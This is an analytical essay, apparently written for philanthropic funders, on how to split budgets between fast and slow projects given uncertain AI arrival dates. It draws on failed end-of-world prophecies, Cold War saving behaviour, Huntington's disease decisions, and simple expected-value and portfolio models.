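The funder should also avoid opening every site at the end of the programme. Suppose the money arrives in 2027 and AI produces a glut of promising drugs from 2031 to 2045. A network that opens in 2037 would run for only nine of those 15 years. If half the sites open in 2031 and the rest in 2037, the network does as much as a full one would in 12 years. Grants from Mousa's call for proposals usually last two years, so a ten-year programme would need four renewals or a funder that makes longer grants.

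### If recruitment stops and AI disappoints

Some young mathematicians are already changing their plans. Before the Riemann proof came out, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed graduate students and postdocs from almost 60 universities for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). According to DeepTech, nearly 70% of the 268 respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three quarters said the pace of AI had reduced their motivation. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expect more difficulty finding an academic post.

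These figures probably overstate how worried young mathematicians are in general. The survey began as a questionnaire for one department, meant to support a letter about the problems AI was causing. People with such problems were more likely to reply. The survey also asked about intentions, and many who say they are less likely to stay will stay anyway.

Lozano-Robledo has heard from students who were heading for graduate school a year ago and are now considering other careers, even law. The greatest worry, Lozano-Robledo writes, is that mathematics is "about to lose an entire generation". An anonymous doctoral student, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), has decided to leave academia after finishing. The reason is a growing belief that the profession is becoming unrecognisable, rather than job security or AI's superior ability, so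 more jobs would not persuade the student to stay.

Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, sees the loss of students as the real threat to mathematics. The damage would appear slowly. Suppose researchers work for 35 years and a field stops admitting doctoral students for ten. Students already enrolled keep graduating for about five years, so the field looks healthy at first. By year 15 it has lost ten years of graduates, or 29% of its researchers. Replacing them quickly would mean training far more students than usual with fewer teachers, and a small specialty might have no teachers left.

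Metaculus users give a one-in-four chance that general AI arrives after October 2036. If it does, a field that stopped recruiting in 2026 will have gone years without new researchers while still needing them. Suppose a typical doctorate is worth three times its cost in that case and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is three quarters of its cost, so a funder should not pay for it. But the first few students in each specialty preserve its knowledge, and if their training is worth ten times its cost in that case, the funder should still pay for it. On these figures, a field should admit fewer students but not stop entirely.

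Recruitment also matters if AI does well. Somebody has to check that 5,600 lines of definitions mean what they should, and young mathematicians have reason to learn how. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can check their own papers in Lean. About 17% of the survey's respondents already pay $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT, often from a small stipend. A funder could cover that for $2,400 a year per student, though more than half of those who use AI in their research dislike using it.

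Lozano-Robledo tells students to "keep calm and carry on", but admits that this is easier to say with a permanent job. Students who follow this advice risk spending five years on skills that nobody will pay for, while everyone else gains some protection in case AI falls short of expectations. Funders who want that protection could share the risk, for example by promising each student a year's salary to retrain if AI takes over the work.

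## What people did when they expected the world to change soon

People have often expected the world to end, or to change completely, by a certain date, and some of them gave up crops, savings or schooling because of it. Their losses give donors some idea of the harm that can come from abandoning long-term investments too early. Mathematics departments would make the same mistake if they stopped training students in 2026 and still needed mathematicians in 2040.

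Someone who drops a task saves its cost, C, but loses its benefit, B, if the world carries on. Dropping the task makes sense only if the chance that the change comes in time, and makes the benefit worthless, is above

1 − C/B.

A farmer whose potatoes are worth five times the labour of digging them up should leave them in the ground only if more than 80% sure that nobody will need them.

### Potatoes left in the ground in 1844

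William Miller, a farmer in New York State, read the 2,300 days mentioned in a verse of the Book of Daniel as years, counted from 457 BC and concluded that Christ would return in 1843. According to American Heritage's *The Trumpeter Of Doomsday*, he reached the same year by four other calculations. By the calendar Miller used, 1843 ended on 21 March 1844. When nothing had happened by then, he admitted his mistake, but that summer some of his followers settled on a new date, 22 October 1844.

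*The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 4* (Froom, 1954) describes what believers did in the last week before that date. Merchants closed their shops, and farmers left potatoes undug and apples on the trees. Teachers, magistrates and customs officers resigned. Many gave their goods to the poor, and others had already sold property to pay for spreading the warning. Believers also settled their debts, and some who had cheated the American government sent it money.

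Historians have argued for a century about how much of this happened. Land (1994), in *The Historians and the Millerites*, traces many of the wilder stories to a popular 1924 book by Clara Endicott Sears, who relied partly on second-hand memories. Sears wrote that believers gave away their property and waited in graveyards in white robes. Textbooks repeated such stories for decades. Francis Nichol replied in 1944 that the tales of robes and madness rested on rumour. He edited the paper of the Seventh-day Adventists, a church that grew out of Miller's movement. Many historians accepted his argument, though a later scholar concluded that he sometimes deliberately misinterpreted the evidence.

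Froom belonged to the same church and wanted to show that the Millerites were sober people, so he had little reason to invent abandoned harvests. He admired them, though, as signs of devotion. American Heritage says only that "some" farmers, shopkeepers and workers stopped work. It seems safe to conclude that a number of believers lost a crop or a job, but nobody knows how many.

Believers who abandoned their potatoes in October had presumably planted them that spring, when Miller was still saying that the end was very near. Even convinced believers seem to have kept farming until they had an exact date. Many had little time to do anything else, since most of those who waited on 22 October had only recently heard the warning, according to *Millerites*, a reference book entry.

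The churches suffered for longer than the farmers. In 1846 the Baptists of Vermont called the episode the greatest calamity since their organisation was founded, and local newspapers reported that religious revivals had almost stopped. Similarly, if funders cut programmes because they expect transformative AI by a certain year and it doesn't arrive, their colleagues may ignore the next warning, even if the evidence for it is much better.

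### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In 1856 Nongqawuse, a teenage girl in what is now South Africa, said that two strangers had spoken to her by a river. According to Peires in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, the men said they were people who had died long ago. They told her that people must kill all their cattle, because defiled hands had reared them, and promised that the whole Xhosa nation would then rise from the dead. Sarhili, the paramount chief, supported the prophecy.

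Over the next year, the Xhosa killed an estimated 300,000 to 400,000 cattle and destroyed their grain stores, according to Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026). About 40,000 people died in the famine that followed. Many others had to work on colonial farms, and the Xhosa never recovered the strength to resist the colony.

Colonial writers blamed the Xhosa cattle killing on African irrationality, and officials accused the chiefs of planning it. Peires rejected the officials' accusation in *The Late Great Plot*, although earlier historians had hesitated to dismiss it because so many documents support it. He thought those documents reveal a great deal about Sir George Grey, the British governor, and nothing about the Xhosa. According to South African History Online's *Cattle Killing Movement*, most surviving sources come from the archives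 of colonialists or their supporters, so any account of what ordinary believers thought is uncertain.

Peires's own explanation starts with lungsickness, a cattle disease that reached the Xhosa in 1854 and killed more than 100,000 of their animals. Many Xhosa believed that witchcraft had contaminated the herds and that tainted cattle would infect the pure new ones about to rise. They had also lost large areas of land in the wars of 1812 and 1819, and Britain annexed about half of what remained in 1847. They lost another war in 1853.

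A herder who expected disease to take most of the herd gave up less by killing it than one who expected it to survive. But the prophecy also said the new world would come only if people killed their cattle, so believers could not keep theirs and wait to see whether the dead rose. Most donors can keep funding a school while they wait for AI, because the school does nothing to delay it.

The two episodes also differ in how well people could recover. A Millerite farmer who lost a crop could plant again in spring, whereas a family without cattle or grain had nothing to live on until then. For a funder, postponing a grant for a year is closer to the farmer's loss, while closing the only laboratory that studies a disease and letting its staff disperse is closer to the family's.

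### Five dollars now or $500 later

Harold Camping, a Californian radio preacher, told his listeners that the end of the world would begin on 21 May 2011. In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) used the prediction to measure religious belief with real money, which they think they were the first to do.

Shortly before 21 May, the date Camping had predicted, researchers offered his followers a series of choices between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later. The later payment would come after that date, so it was worth nothing to anyone sure that Camping was right. The researchers made the same offers to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but no longer set a date.

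Nearly all of Camping's followers took the $5, however large the later sum, while the Adventists were generally willing to wait for a modest increase. This comparison makes it unlikely that the followers were simply short of cash or doubted that the researchers would pay.

By the formula above, choosing $5 now over $500 later makes financial sense only for someone more than 99% sure that the later money will be useless. Someone 98% sure would expect to gain $10 by waiting.

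Augenblick and colleagues wanted to know whether people hold religious beliefs partly because they value the beliefs themselves. The idea came from Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet because the possible reward is so large. If followers valued their belief but privately doubted it, a large enough payment should have tempted some of them to hedge. Raising the payment to $500, a hundred times the alternative, made almost no difference, so most of them probably meant what they said. But a secret doubter might still have refused the money because accepting it would have felt like a betrayal. The experiment also involved only a few dozen people, and $500 is worth much less than a house or a career.

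No probability in the AI forecasts is close to 99%. Metaculus users give a one-in-four chance that AI will arrive after October 2036. Someone who accepts that estimate and thinks money will be worthless once AI arrives should still value a promise of $500 in late 2036 at about $125, before ordinary discounting. Treating the median date of November 2030 as a deadline and giving the promise no value would repeat the mistake of Camping's followers.

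### Doom and plenty in the atomic age

Some predictions of upheaval came from people with better evidence. In "The Future of Man", a 1951 essay for *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that unless something unforeseeable happened, before the end of the century human life would end, civilisation would collapse after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single world government would control all the major weapons.

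None of the outcomes Russell predicted happened, so he was wrong to think he had covered nearly every possibility. But the danger he described may have been real. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe had been 2% every year, the world would have had a 37% chance of reaching 2000 without one. Part of his error may therefore be explained by luck and by the efforts of people who shared his fears, including Russell, who spent years campaigning against nuclear weapons.

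Fear of nuclear war also seems to have affected how much people saved. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), Slemrod reasoned that people who expect a catastrophe have less reason to put off spending because they have a shorter future to plan for. Slemrod added a measure of the perceived threat, such as the setting of the atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock, to a standard model of American saving. The first version of the work, *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), reported a large effect in every test, but Slemrod did not consider the tests conclusive. Many other things changed along with the Clock, and only a few decades of data existed.

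Slemrod then compared 20 rich countries between 1981 and 1984 in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*. Where 10% more of the population thought a world war likely, the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower, after allowing for other influences on saving. That is a very large effect for a survey answer, and with only 20 countries, some unmeasured difference, such as the generosity of state pensions, could explain part of it.

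Evidence on individuals makes the link more believable. Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, analysed telephone surveys from April and October 1990, as the Cold War was ending. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and planned to save less. This held after they accounted for income-related, demographic and psychological differences, so general gloominess is probably not the whole explanation.

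Suppose a household with an income of $50,000 a year saved 4.1 percentage points less of its income for 30 years, and savings earned 4% a year. It would have an extra $61,500 to spend over that period but about $115,000 less in savings at the end. That would be a reasonable trade for people who faced a serious risk of dying in a war, but a poor one for people whose fear came only from newspaper coverage.

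Others expected nuclear energy to bring abundance. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the American Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". He also expected famine to end, and people to live far longer once they understood what causes aging. Amodei has very similar hopes for AI.

More than 70 years later, American households still have electricity meters, although nuclear reactors supply nearly a fifth of the country's power. Famines have become much rarer and Americans live about nine years longer, mostly because of better crops, vaccines and medical care rather than cheap atomic energy. Much of that progress came from slow work that was already under way in 1954. The Rockefeller Foundation, for example, had been paying for wheat breeding in Mexico since the 1940s, and the new varieties greatly increased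 harvests in India and Pakistan in the 1960s. If the foundation had stopped because it expected free energy to solve hunger soon, many people would have gone hungry.

### End-times belief and climate policy

A belief that the world will end could also weaken support for work to help future generations. *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance* (Barker and Bearce, 2013) found that Americans who believe in the Second Coming were less likely than others to support policies against global warming. The belief lowered by more than 12% the probability of strongly agreeing that the government should act. Barker and Bearce argued that such people see less point in protecting a planet they don't expect to last.

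Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?* disputes this explanation. Its author had spent 14 months interviewing conservative Christians and running nine focus groups. Respondents in Barker and Bearce's survey said whether they agreed that global warming requires immediate government action to prevent environmental devastation and catastrophic loss of life. Someone could disagree because they distrust the government, doubt that warming is happening, or think only the Bible can foretell a catastrophe. Barker and Bearce tried to account for doubts about warming by using distrust of the media as a stand-in, but that does not address the other two reasons.

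The focus groups revealed a difference that the survey had missed. In a small Pentecostal church whose pastor preached that the last days had begun, one woman said the loss of polar bears was "just a part of the world coming to an end". She thought climate research was a waste of money. Most people in the other groups believed that Jesus would return but did not think it would be soon. They had bank accounts and sent their children to college, and they rejected the idea that their belief excused them from looking after the world.

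The critic saw little sign that these people did much for the environment beyond recycling, so their answers may describe ideals more than habits. Still, the Millerites showed the same pattern, and went on planting until they had a specific date. People who believe that everything will change one day seem to plan much as they otherwise would, but their plans can change a lot once they believe it is about to happen.

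That matters for how researchers talk about AI. A forecast of "probably by 2030, but quite possibly after 2036" gives a climate funder a reason to adjust a budget. If a newspaper shortens it to "AI will change everything by 2030", some readers may respond as the Pentecostal congregation did.

### A hazard that people could check

Cutting back on long-term investment is sometimes the right response. Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that reduces life expectancy to about 60, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compared people who had started out with the same risk. Those who turned out to carry the mutation completed less education and job training than those who did not.

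The size of the response looks sensible. Oster and colleagues estimated that the chance of attending college falls by about 1% for each 1% fall in life expectancy. For someone who would otherwise live to 78, a life expectancy of 60 is a fall of 23%, so their chance of attending college would also fall by roughly 23%. If a degree raises pay from age 22 and the disease ends a career at 47 instead of 65, the degree loses 23% of its value at a 4% discount rate. The close match is partly luck, since it depends on the ages I chose, but the response is still far more proportionate than that of Camping's followers.

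 Early symptoms may also explain part of the gap, because some carriers may have left education when they already felt unwell.

People who chose not to find out about the hazard made the opposite mistake. NBER's *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2012) summarises the same researchers' study of 1,001 people at risk of Huntington's who had decided against a genetic test. The test is completely accurate and costs little, but fewer than 10% of people at risk take it before symptoms appear. Those who had not taken it greatly underestimated their risk and made decisions about marriage, children, education and retirement as if they were healthy.

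People with an even chance of carrying the mutation had a life expectancy of about 69, or 12% below normal. That should have led them to change their plans modestly, but they changed nothing. Oster and colleagues think people choose hope, rather than being ignorant of the risk, because it makes the years before any symptoms happier, and that some save too little for the illness as a result.

Conrad suspects something similar among funders outside AI, who may not want to believe that their field is about to change. Funders can't take a test that settles when transformative AI will arrive, but they can at least read the forecasts. Ignoring the forecasts altogether amounts to assuming that the risk is zero.

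### Whether failed prophecies are evidence about AI

Sceptics sometimes group forecasts of transformative AI with Miller's and Camping's failed predictions of the end of the world. Many such predictions have failed, so it is reasonable to start with little trust in a new one, but the strength of the evidence for it matters more than the number of past failures. Suppose only one in a hundred confident predictions of imminent upheaval comes true. Evidence that is 50 times as likely to appear if the upheaval is coming as if it isn't would still raise the chance to about one in three.

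The list is also a biased sample, because it tends to leave out people whose predictions came true. They are remembered as scientists or statesmen, while Miller is remembered as a prophet because he failed. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". That year Leo Szilard, another physicist, thought of the chain reaction that would release it, and 12 years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Histories of failed predictions rarely mention Szilard's insight or Rutherford's mistaken reassurance.

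Miller based his prediction on a passage of scripture, and nothing that happened before 1843 could have shown that he had misread it. Forecasts of AI depend on test scores, computing power and the speed of research, which people can check before the predicted date. Those checks have shown errors in both directions, though most of the larger ones were underestimates. This doesn't prove that AI will transform the world soon.

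Some of Miller's habits are still worth avoiding. His five calculations all pointed to 1843, which must have seemed like strong confirmation, but he based them all on the Bible. AI forecasts that agree can mislead in the same way if they share data and assumptions. Miller's followers also saw signs of the end in northern lights, tornadoes and the bright comet of 1843. Someone who takes every new AI model as proof of short timelines should be able to describe a model that would have been evidence against short timelines.

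The stories also make overreaction seem more common than it was, because newspapers had no reason to mock a farmer who expected the end and harvested his potatoes anyway. A donor can take these cases as a warning about what people do once they are certain of a date, but can't use them to predict how many people will become certain about AI or when it will arrive.

### The aid cuts of 2025

Funders can also lose a lot by assuming that the world will stay as it is. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered a 90-day freeze on American development aid. By 10 March, his administration was cancelling 83% of the programmes run by USAID, the main American aid agency. Clinics and charities that had expected American funding for years to come had weeks to replace it.

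Conrad complains that few funders had prepared for a second Trump term, or for the repeal of most of the Inflation Reduction Act, the main US climate spending law. But Conrad largely accepts a more hopeful view of what is left of the law.

The complaint is a little unfair to the health funders. The election was close to even, but the near-abolition of USAID was much less likely. Trump had proposed deep cuts to aid in his first term, and Congress had refused them. If a funder in 2024 thought a second Trump term had a one-in-five chance of bringing cuts on this scale, the overall chance was about 10%. Preparing would then have been worthwhile only if it could prevent losses of more than ten times its cost. The election odds alone would suggest a threshold of only twice the cost.

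Some preparations would have passed even that test. Suppose a charity had bought $1 million of HIV drugs a year early and stored them near the clinics. Patients would have used the pills whoever won, so buying early would have cost only about $40,000 in interest at 4%, plus storage. With a 10% chance of cuts, the stock would have been worth buying if it prevented more than about $400,000 of harm when deliveries stopped. The charity could have done this without being sure of the result or giving up any of its other work.

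## Dividing resources between early and late arrival

A charity that bought HIV drugs a year early would have given up very little, but most preparation for AI takes money from something else. A funder with a fixed budget has to decide how to divide it between projects that produce benefits soon and projects that produce them only if transformative AI comes late.

### How much better a slow project has to be

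Compare a fast project that is sure to work with a slow one that pays off only if the world has not changed by then. If the chance of that is p, the slow project is the better choice only if, in an unchanged world, it would be worth more than

1/p

times as much as the fast one. The school would be worth three times as much as the medicine, so if nothing survives the transition, the donor should fund it only if p is above one third.

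If the chance of no great change within ten years is 10%, a slow project must be worth more than ten times as much as a fast one to have the higher expected value. An animal welfare donor got this wrong in a 2026 forum post, writing that few people put that chance below 10% and that a slow project worth more than five times a fast one should therefore still win. At 10%, a slow project worth five times as much has only half the fast one's expected value.

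If a share k of the slow project's benefit survives the transition, the right multiple is 1/[p + (1 − p)k], which falls quickly as k rises. At p = 10%, the multiple is 5 if k is about one ninth, but only 2.5 if k is one third.

Metaculus forecasts imply about a 44% chance that general AI will not have arrived by the end of 2031, and about a 25% chance that it still will not have arrived by the end of 2036. With k = 0, a project whose benefits arrive in 2031 therefore has to be 2.3 times as good as a fast one, and a project whose benefits arrive in 2036 has to be about four times as good.

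Toby Ord worries less about this. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he accepts that the risk of being overtaken by AI could cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or a half, but says this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative. He once thought it was too late to write another book. He now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

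Tenfold gaps are plausible when someone is choosing between founding an organisation and joining one, but less likely between two programmes that a careful funder already likes. Even without AI, for example, the animal welfare donor did not think shrimp stunning was massively worse than work that pays off in ten or twenty years.

Even without transformative AI, long projects need large potential benefits to be worthwhile. Research on the welfare of wild animals may take 15 years or more to produce results, and it needs steady funding and a stable government throughout. If a project depends on five such conditions, each with a 97% chance of holding in any year, the chance that all five hold for 15 years is about 10%. The project's benefits must then be about ten times those of a project certain to succeed for the two to have equal expected value. An even chance that transformative AI arrives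 by then and prevents those benefits raises the multiple to about twenty.

### Splitting a budget

Returns diminish as the best opportunities run out, so a funder has reason to split the budget rather than put all of it into whichever project won this comparison. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, their chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources they spend. Each doubling of resources then adds about the same amount to that chance, so an extra dollar adds less the more has already been spent.

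Let s be the share of a budget that goes to projects that pay off only if AI comes late, which has probability p. The rest goes to projects that pay off only if it comes early. With logarithmic returns and equal stakes, the expected value is

p · ln(s) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − s),

which is highest when s = p. A funder who sees a 25% chance of late arrival should spend 25% of the money on it. If success matters three times as much when AI comes late, the share rises to half.

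Many fast projects do good whether AI arrives early or late, since pain relief in 2027 helps whatever happens in 2035. The best share for slow projects is then p/(1 + p), or 20% when p is 25%. The split also depends on how fast returns diminish. If returns rise with the square root of spending, the best share for slow projects in the original case falls from 25% to 10%.

Cotton-Barratt compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that people could target early work 1.5 times as well, and that the later problem would eventually receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these estimates makes extra early work about three times as valuable as extra later work. When Cotton-Barratt instead assumed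 that work on a problem attracts more work, the later work was about one and a half times as valuable as the early work.

Metaculus users now give odds of about three to one that general AI arrives by late 2036. Replacing the odds of 0.22 with 3 would make early work nearly 14 times as valuable as in either calculation. But far more people now work on early scenarios, which lowers the value of adding one more person.

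The amounts in these formulas are total spending by all funders, so a small donor should not copy the ideal split. Suppose funders in a field have put $90 million into projects for late arrival and $10 million into projects for early arrival, and early and late arrival are equally likely. An extra dollar for early arrival then does nine times as much good as one for late arrival, and someone with $10,000 should give it all to early arrival. A funder with $100 million can correct the imbalance alone by putting $90 million into early arrival and $10 million into late.

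Whether early or late arrival is underfunded depends on the field. The animal welfare donor thought most funders there were doing little to favour quick results. Ord thinks people who work on AI safety have the opposite problem and may be betting on early arrival more than hedging against it. He wants somebody to prepare for each plausible date, but doesn't think everyone needs to prepare for all of them.

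### Cook's model of fast and slow spending

Tristan Cook's advice to shift money towards fast interventions came with a model in which a fund chooses its spending year by year. Let M be the fund's money, r the return on its investments, x its yearly spending on fast interventions and y its yearly spending on slow ones. Then

dM/dt = rM − x − y.

Slow spending builds up a stock of lasting benefit, B, which fades at a rate λ:

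dB/dt = c · y^α − λB.

Returns diminish if α is below 1. The fund chooses x and y to maximise

U = ∫ e^(−ρt) · {[(a · x)^α + B] · S(t) + q · M^α · f(t)} dt,

where a and c set how effective each kind of spending is. The part in square brackets is each year's benefit, which counts only if AGI has not arrived. The last term allows for a warning. With probability q, the fund learns a year ahead that AGI is coming and spends everything it has left on fast interventions, and f(t) is the probability density of arrival at time t. (Cook lets α differ between fast and slow spending but assumes in the examples that returns diminish equally.)

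Cook ran the model with two sets of timelines, one giving AGI a 50% chance by 2040 and 75% by 2061, and the other 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2040. In both, fast interventions did five times as much good as slow ones in the first year but a quarter as much over the long run. Money grew by 5% a year, the discount rate was 3%, and the chance of a warning was 50%. The fund spent more on fast interventions under the shorter timelines, but it also spent some money on them under the longer timelines, partly because it had already paid for the best slow projects.

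A simpler version shows how the split changes with the median arrival date. It assumes that a slow benefit fades by 5% a year, which roughly fits Cook's figures. The table also assumes that returns rise with the square root of spending and that, for each median date, the yearly chance of arrival is constant.

| Median date for AGI | Value of slow relative to fast, at equal spending | Best share for slow |
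|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.5 times | 86% |
| 2040, seen from 2022 | 1.7 times | 74% |
| 2030, seen from 2022 | 1.2 times | 59% |
| November 2030, seen from December 2026 | 0.8 times | 38% |

When Cook was writing, a median forecast of 2030 for the arrival of transformative AI favored slow interventions over fast ones. That date is now only four years away, so the same forecast favors fast interventions, but more than a third of the money should still go to slow ones.

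Cook said the model is sensitive to its inputs and meant it as an illustration, not a tool for decisions. It assumes that opportunities stay equally good over time and that returns diminish in the same way at any scale. Cook also admitted to treating the ordinary discount rate in a slapdash way.

The plan for a final year of spending also looks weak. With square-root returns, spending ten years' budget in one year does only about three times as much good as a normal year's spending. Forecasters might also disagree about whether the final year had come. A fund considering this plan would first need to find charities that could make good use of a sudden, large increase in funding.

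### Which arrival date gives the most leverage

A funder also needs to know how much their work would achieve in each case. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls this "leverage" and compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The paper is about work on AI itself, but its reasoning also applies to institutions that could affect the transition.

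People who favour prioritising early scenarios argue that fewer people are preparing for them and that the danger of an AI takeover is greater in them. Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. Two of its researchers separately estimated the chance of a very good future if there is no takeover. They multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentrations of power, other catastrophes, bad values among those in charge, and failures of moral reflection or compromise.

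| Automated AI research by | One researcher's estimate | The other's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The researchers think a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power, while a late one makes China more likely to lead. The inputs behind the 0.14 multiply to about 0.16, which narrows the gap but doesn't change the order. Both warn that they could easily have ranked the early date higher if they had made the estimates on a different day.

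Forethought concludes that experienced researchers who can start now should focus on scenarios where transformative AI arrives early, and that funders should focus on arrival closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Work to improve the future if there is no takeover probably helps most when transformative AI is ten or more years away. Much of the institution-building that donors already fund is of this kind.

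These differences matter less than the probabilities. By either researcher's figures, a funder who thought the three dates equally likely, and could reduce the risk equally in each case, would put about 43% of the money into the 2035 scenario instead of a third. If the funder lowered the probability of that scenario from a third to 10%, its share would fall to about 15%.

Another reason to favour early scenarios, given by one of Ord's readers, is that work aimed at them usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. That seems right for technical research, but it is less true of a quick campaign built around whoever holds office in 2027.

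### Why arrival could be late

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred. He points out that AI keeps mastering new tests, but nobody knows how many abilities it still lacks. Companies also cannot keep raising their spending on computing at the same rate, because chip factories take years to build.

The fastest recent gains have come in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer and the AI can try again. Learning to run a profitable café by the same trial and error might require running 100,000 unprofitable ones first. In a separate podcast episode, Wiblin (2026) calls the gap between easily checked tasks and messier ones one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The progress in mathematics since those recordings, including the Riemann proof, is strong evidence about easily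 checked tasks but much weaker evidence about messier work such as running a café.

Even a superintelligent system might start out with no work experience, like a brilliant new graduate. Ord guesses that it could need anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the role, to gain the experience and trust for senior work. A funder could treat this as a delay between AGI and its effects, which would give slow projects more time to produce results.

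Google's statements differ on whether AI is speeding up its own development. In October, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI had automated parts of it. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

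Both could be true if AI does more of the work but people still limit the overall pace. The share of code changes made with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, yet about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. A finding in a safety report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, though seven weeks is long enough for things to have changed. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate also suggests one company's experience may not hold for another.

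Governments could also delay AI on purpose. Ord proposes a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society found a compelling reason to lift it. The moratorium might cap what AI can do, limit how much it improves each year, or restrict the computing power companies use to automate AI research. He thinks the United States and China could agree to this once the danger becomes visible, and could verify it by inspecting or destroying chips.

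Forecasts that leave out deliberate slowing, as the AI Futures Project's did in November, need adjusting for that possibility. If a funder sees a 20% chance of no transition within ten years when nobody intervenes, and a 25% chance of a moratorium that lasts the whole decade, the overall chance of no transition is 40% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2). A ten-year project then has to be 2.5 times as good as a fast one instead of five times. But Ord concedes that a moratorium could leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when it ends. The annual chance of a transition would then be low for years and jump suddenly, so a slow project would be safest if it started as soon as the moratorium did.

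### Keeping a field open

A field that loses all its funding may be hard to restart, as mathematics would be if it lost its mathematicians. The animal welfare donor thought that ending research on wild animals would be a serious loss even if the research had only a 10% chance of still being useful over the next 20 years, but worried about counting the research's value twice.

For example, a small research group might cost $1 million a year to keep open and be impossible to rebuild if it closes. With a 13% yearly hazard, there is about a 25% chance that the transition will not have happened after ten years. A funder should commit all $10 million at the start only if the group would be worth at least $40 million in that case. A funder who pays year by year and stops if the transition comes will spend $5.8 million on average, so the group would need to be worth only about $23 million.

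The option value is the $4.2 million that the second funder expects to save by being able to stop. The ordinary calculation already includes the chance that the group proves useful, so adding it again as "option value" would be the double counting the donor feared. Yearly grants may, however, lead good researchers to leave for more secure jobs. A funder could promise a year's notice and still keep most of the saving.

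### Giving now or later

A biologist who had pledged to give away part of their income reasoned that they wouldn't be around to help anyone in 2040 if superintelligence went badly, and that nobody would need the help if it went well. Both outcomes seemed to favor donating to global health immediately. A reader replied that AI might instead leave billions of people without work or savings while investors grew rich, in which case money saved now could do a lot of good.

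If the money earns 5% a year after inflation, it grows by 63% in ten years. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the transition hasn't happened by then, and that giving would still be as effective as it is today if it hasn't. Waiting is then better only if a dollar given after the transition does on average at least 49% as much good as a dollar given now. If 60% of transitions end in extinction or in abundance for everyone, where the money is useless, a dollar has to do about 1.2 times as much good in the other 40% as it does now. That is possible, because an extra dollar is worth more to people who have lost their incomes. But the saver also has to keep the money, still want to give it away, and find a charity that works in a transformed economy.

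Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is usually worse than dividing resources now, because evidence about when transformative AI will arrive builds slowly and then comes suddenly. Suppose a donor has equal trust in two forecasters, one who gives AI a 20% chance of arriving each year and one who gives it 1%. After a year in which it doesn't arrive, the donor should still give the first forecaster a 45% chance of being right. If the donor had waited that year, patients the money could have treated would have gone without medicine.

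Ord compares the problem to that of a town below a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The mayor should prepare an evacuation plan now and also start building earthworks to divert the lava. The mayor should not use uncertainty about the date to justify assuming whichever date suits the budget.

Conrad also wants grantmakers outside AI to look beyond their usual programmes for projects that could do 10 to 100 times as much good as their normal standard if transformative AI arrives soon. Under the break-even rule, a project that does ten times as much good as an ordinary grant if AI arrives early, and none otherwise, needs only a 10% chance of early arrival to match that grant. There is reason to doubt estimates of such large benefits, because nobody has yet seen one of these projects work.

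### Hedges, safe choices and habits

A hedge does well when the rest of the portfolio does badly, though funders often use the word for any cautious choice. A health funder whose grants would all produce their benefits after 2040 could hedge against early arrival by buying bednets, which help people sooner. If the funder already bought only bednets, buying more would not be a hedge against early arrival.

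Donors can also hedge through their investments. *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* examines whether donors who fund AI alignment should buy shares in companies that would do especially well if transformative AI came early, so that the donors would have more money when they needed it. This strategy usually looked worse than an ordinary portfolio bought partly with borrowed money, though not under every assumption. The case for it is weaker still for a poverty fund that expects AI to end poverty, because the shares would pay out when the fund needed the money least. The case is stronger for a fund that expects AI to put its beneficiaries out of work.

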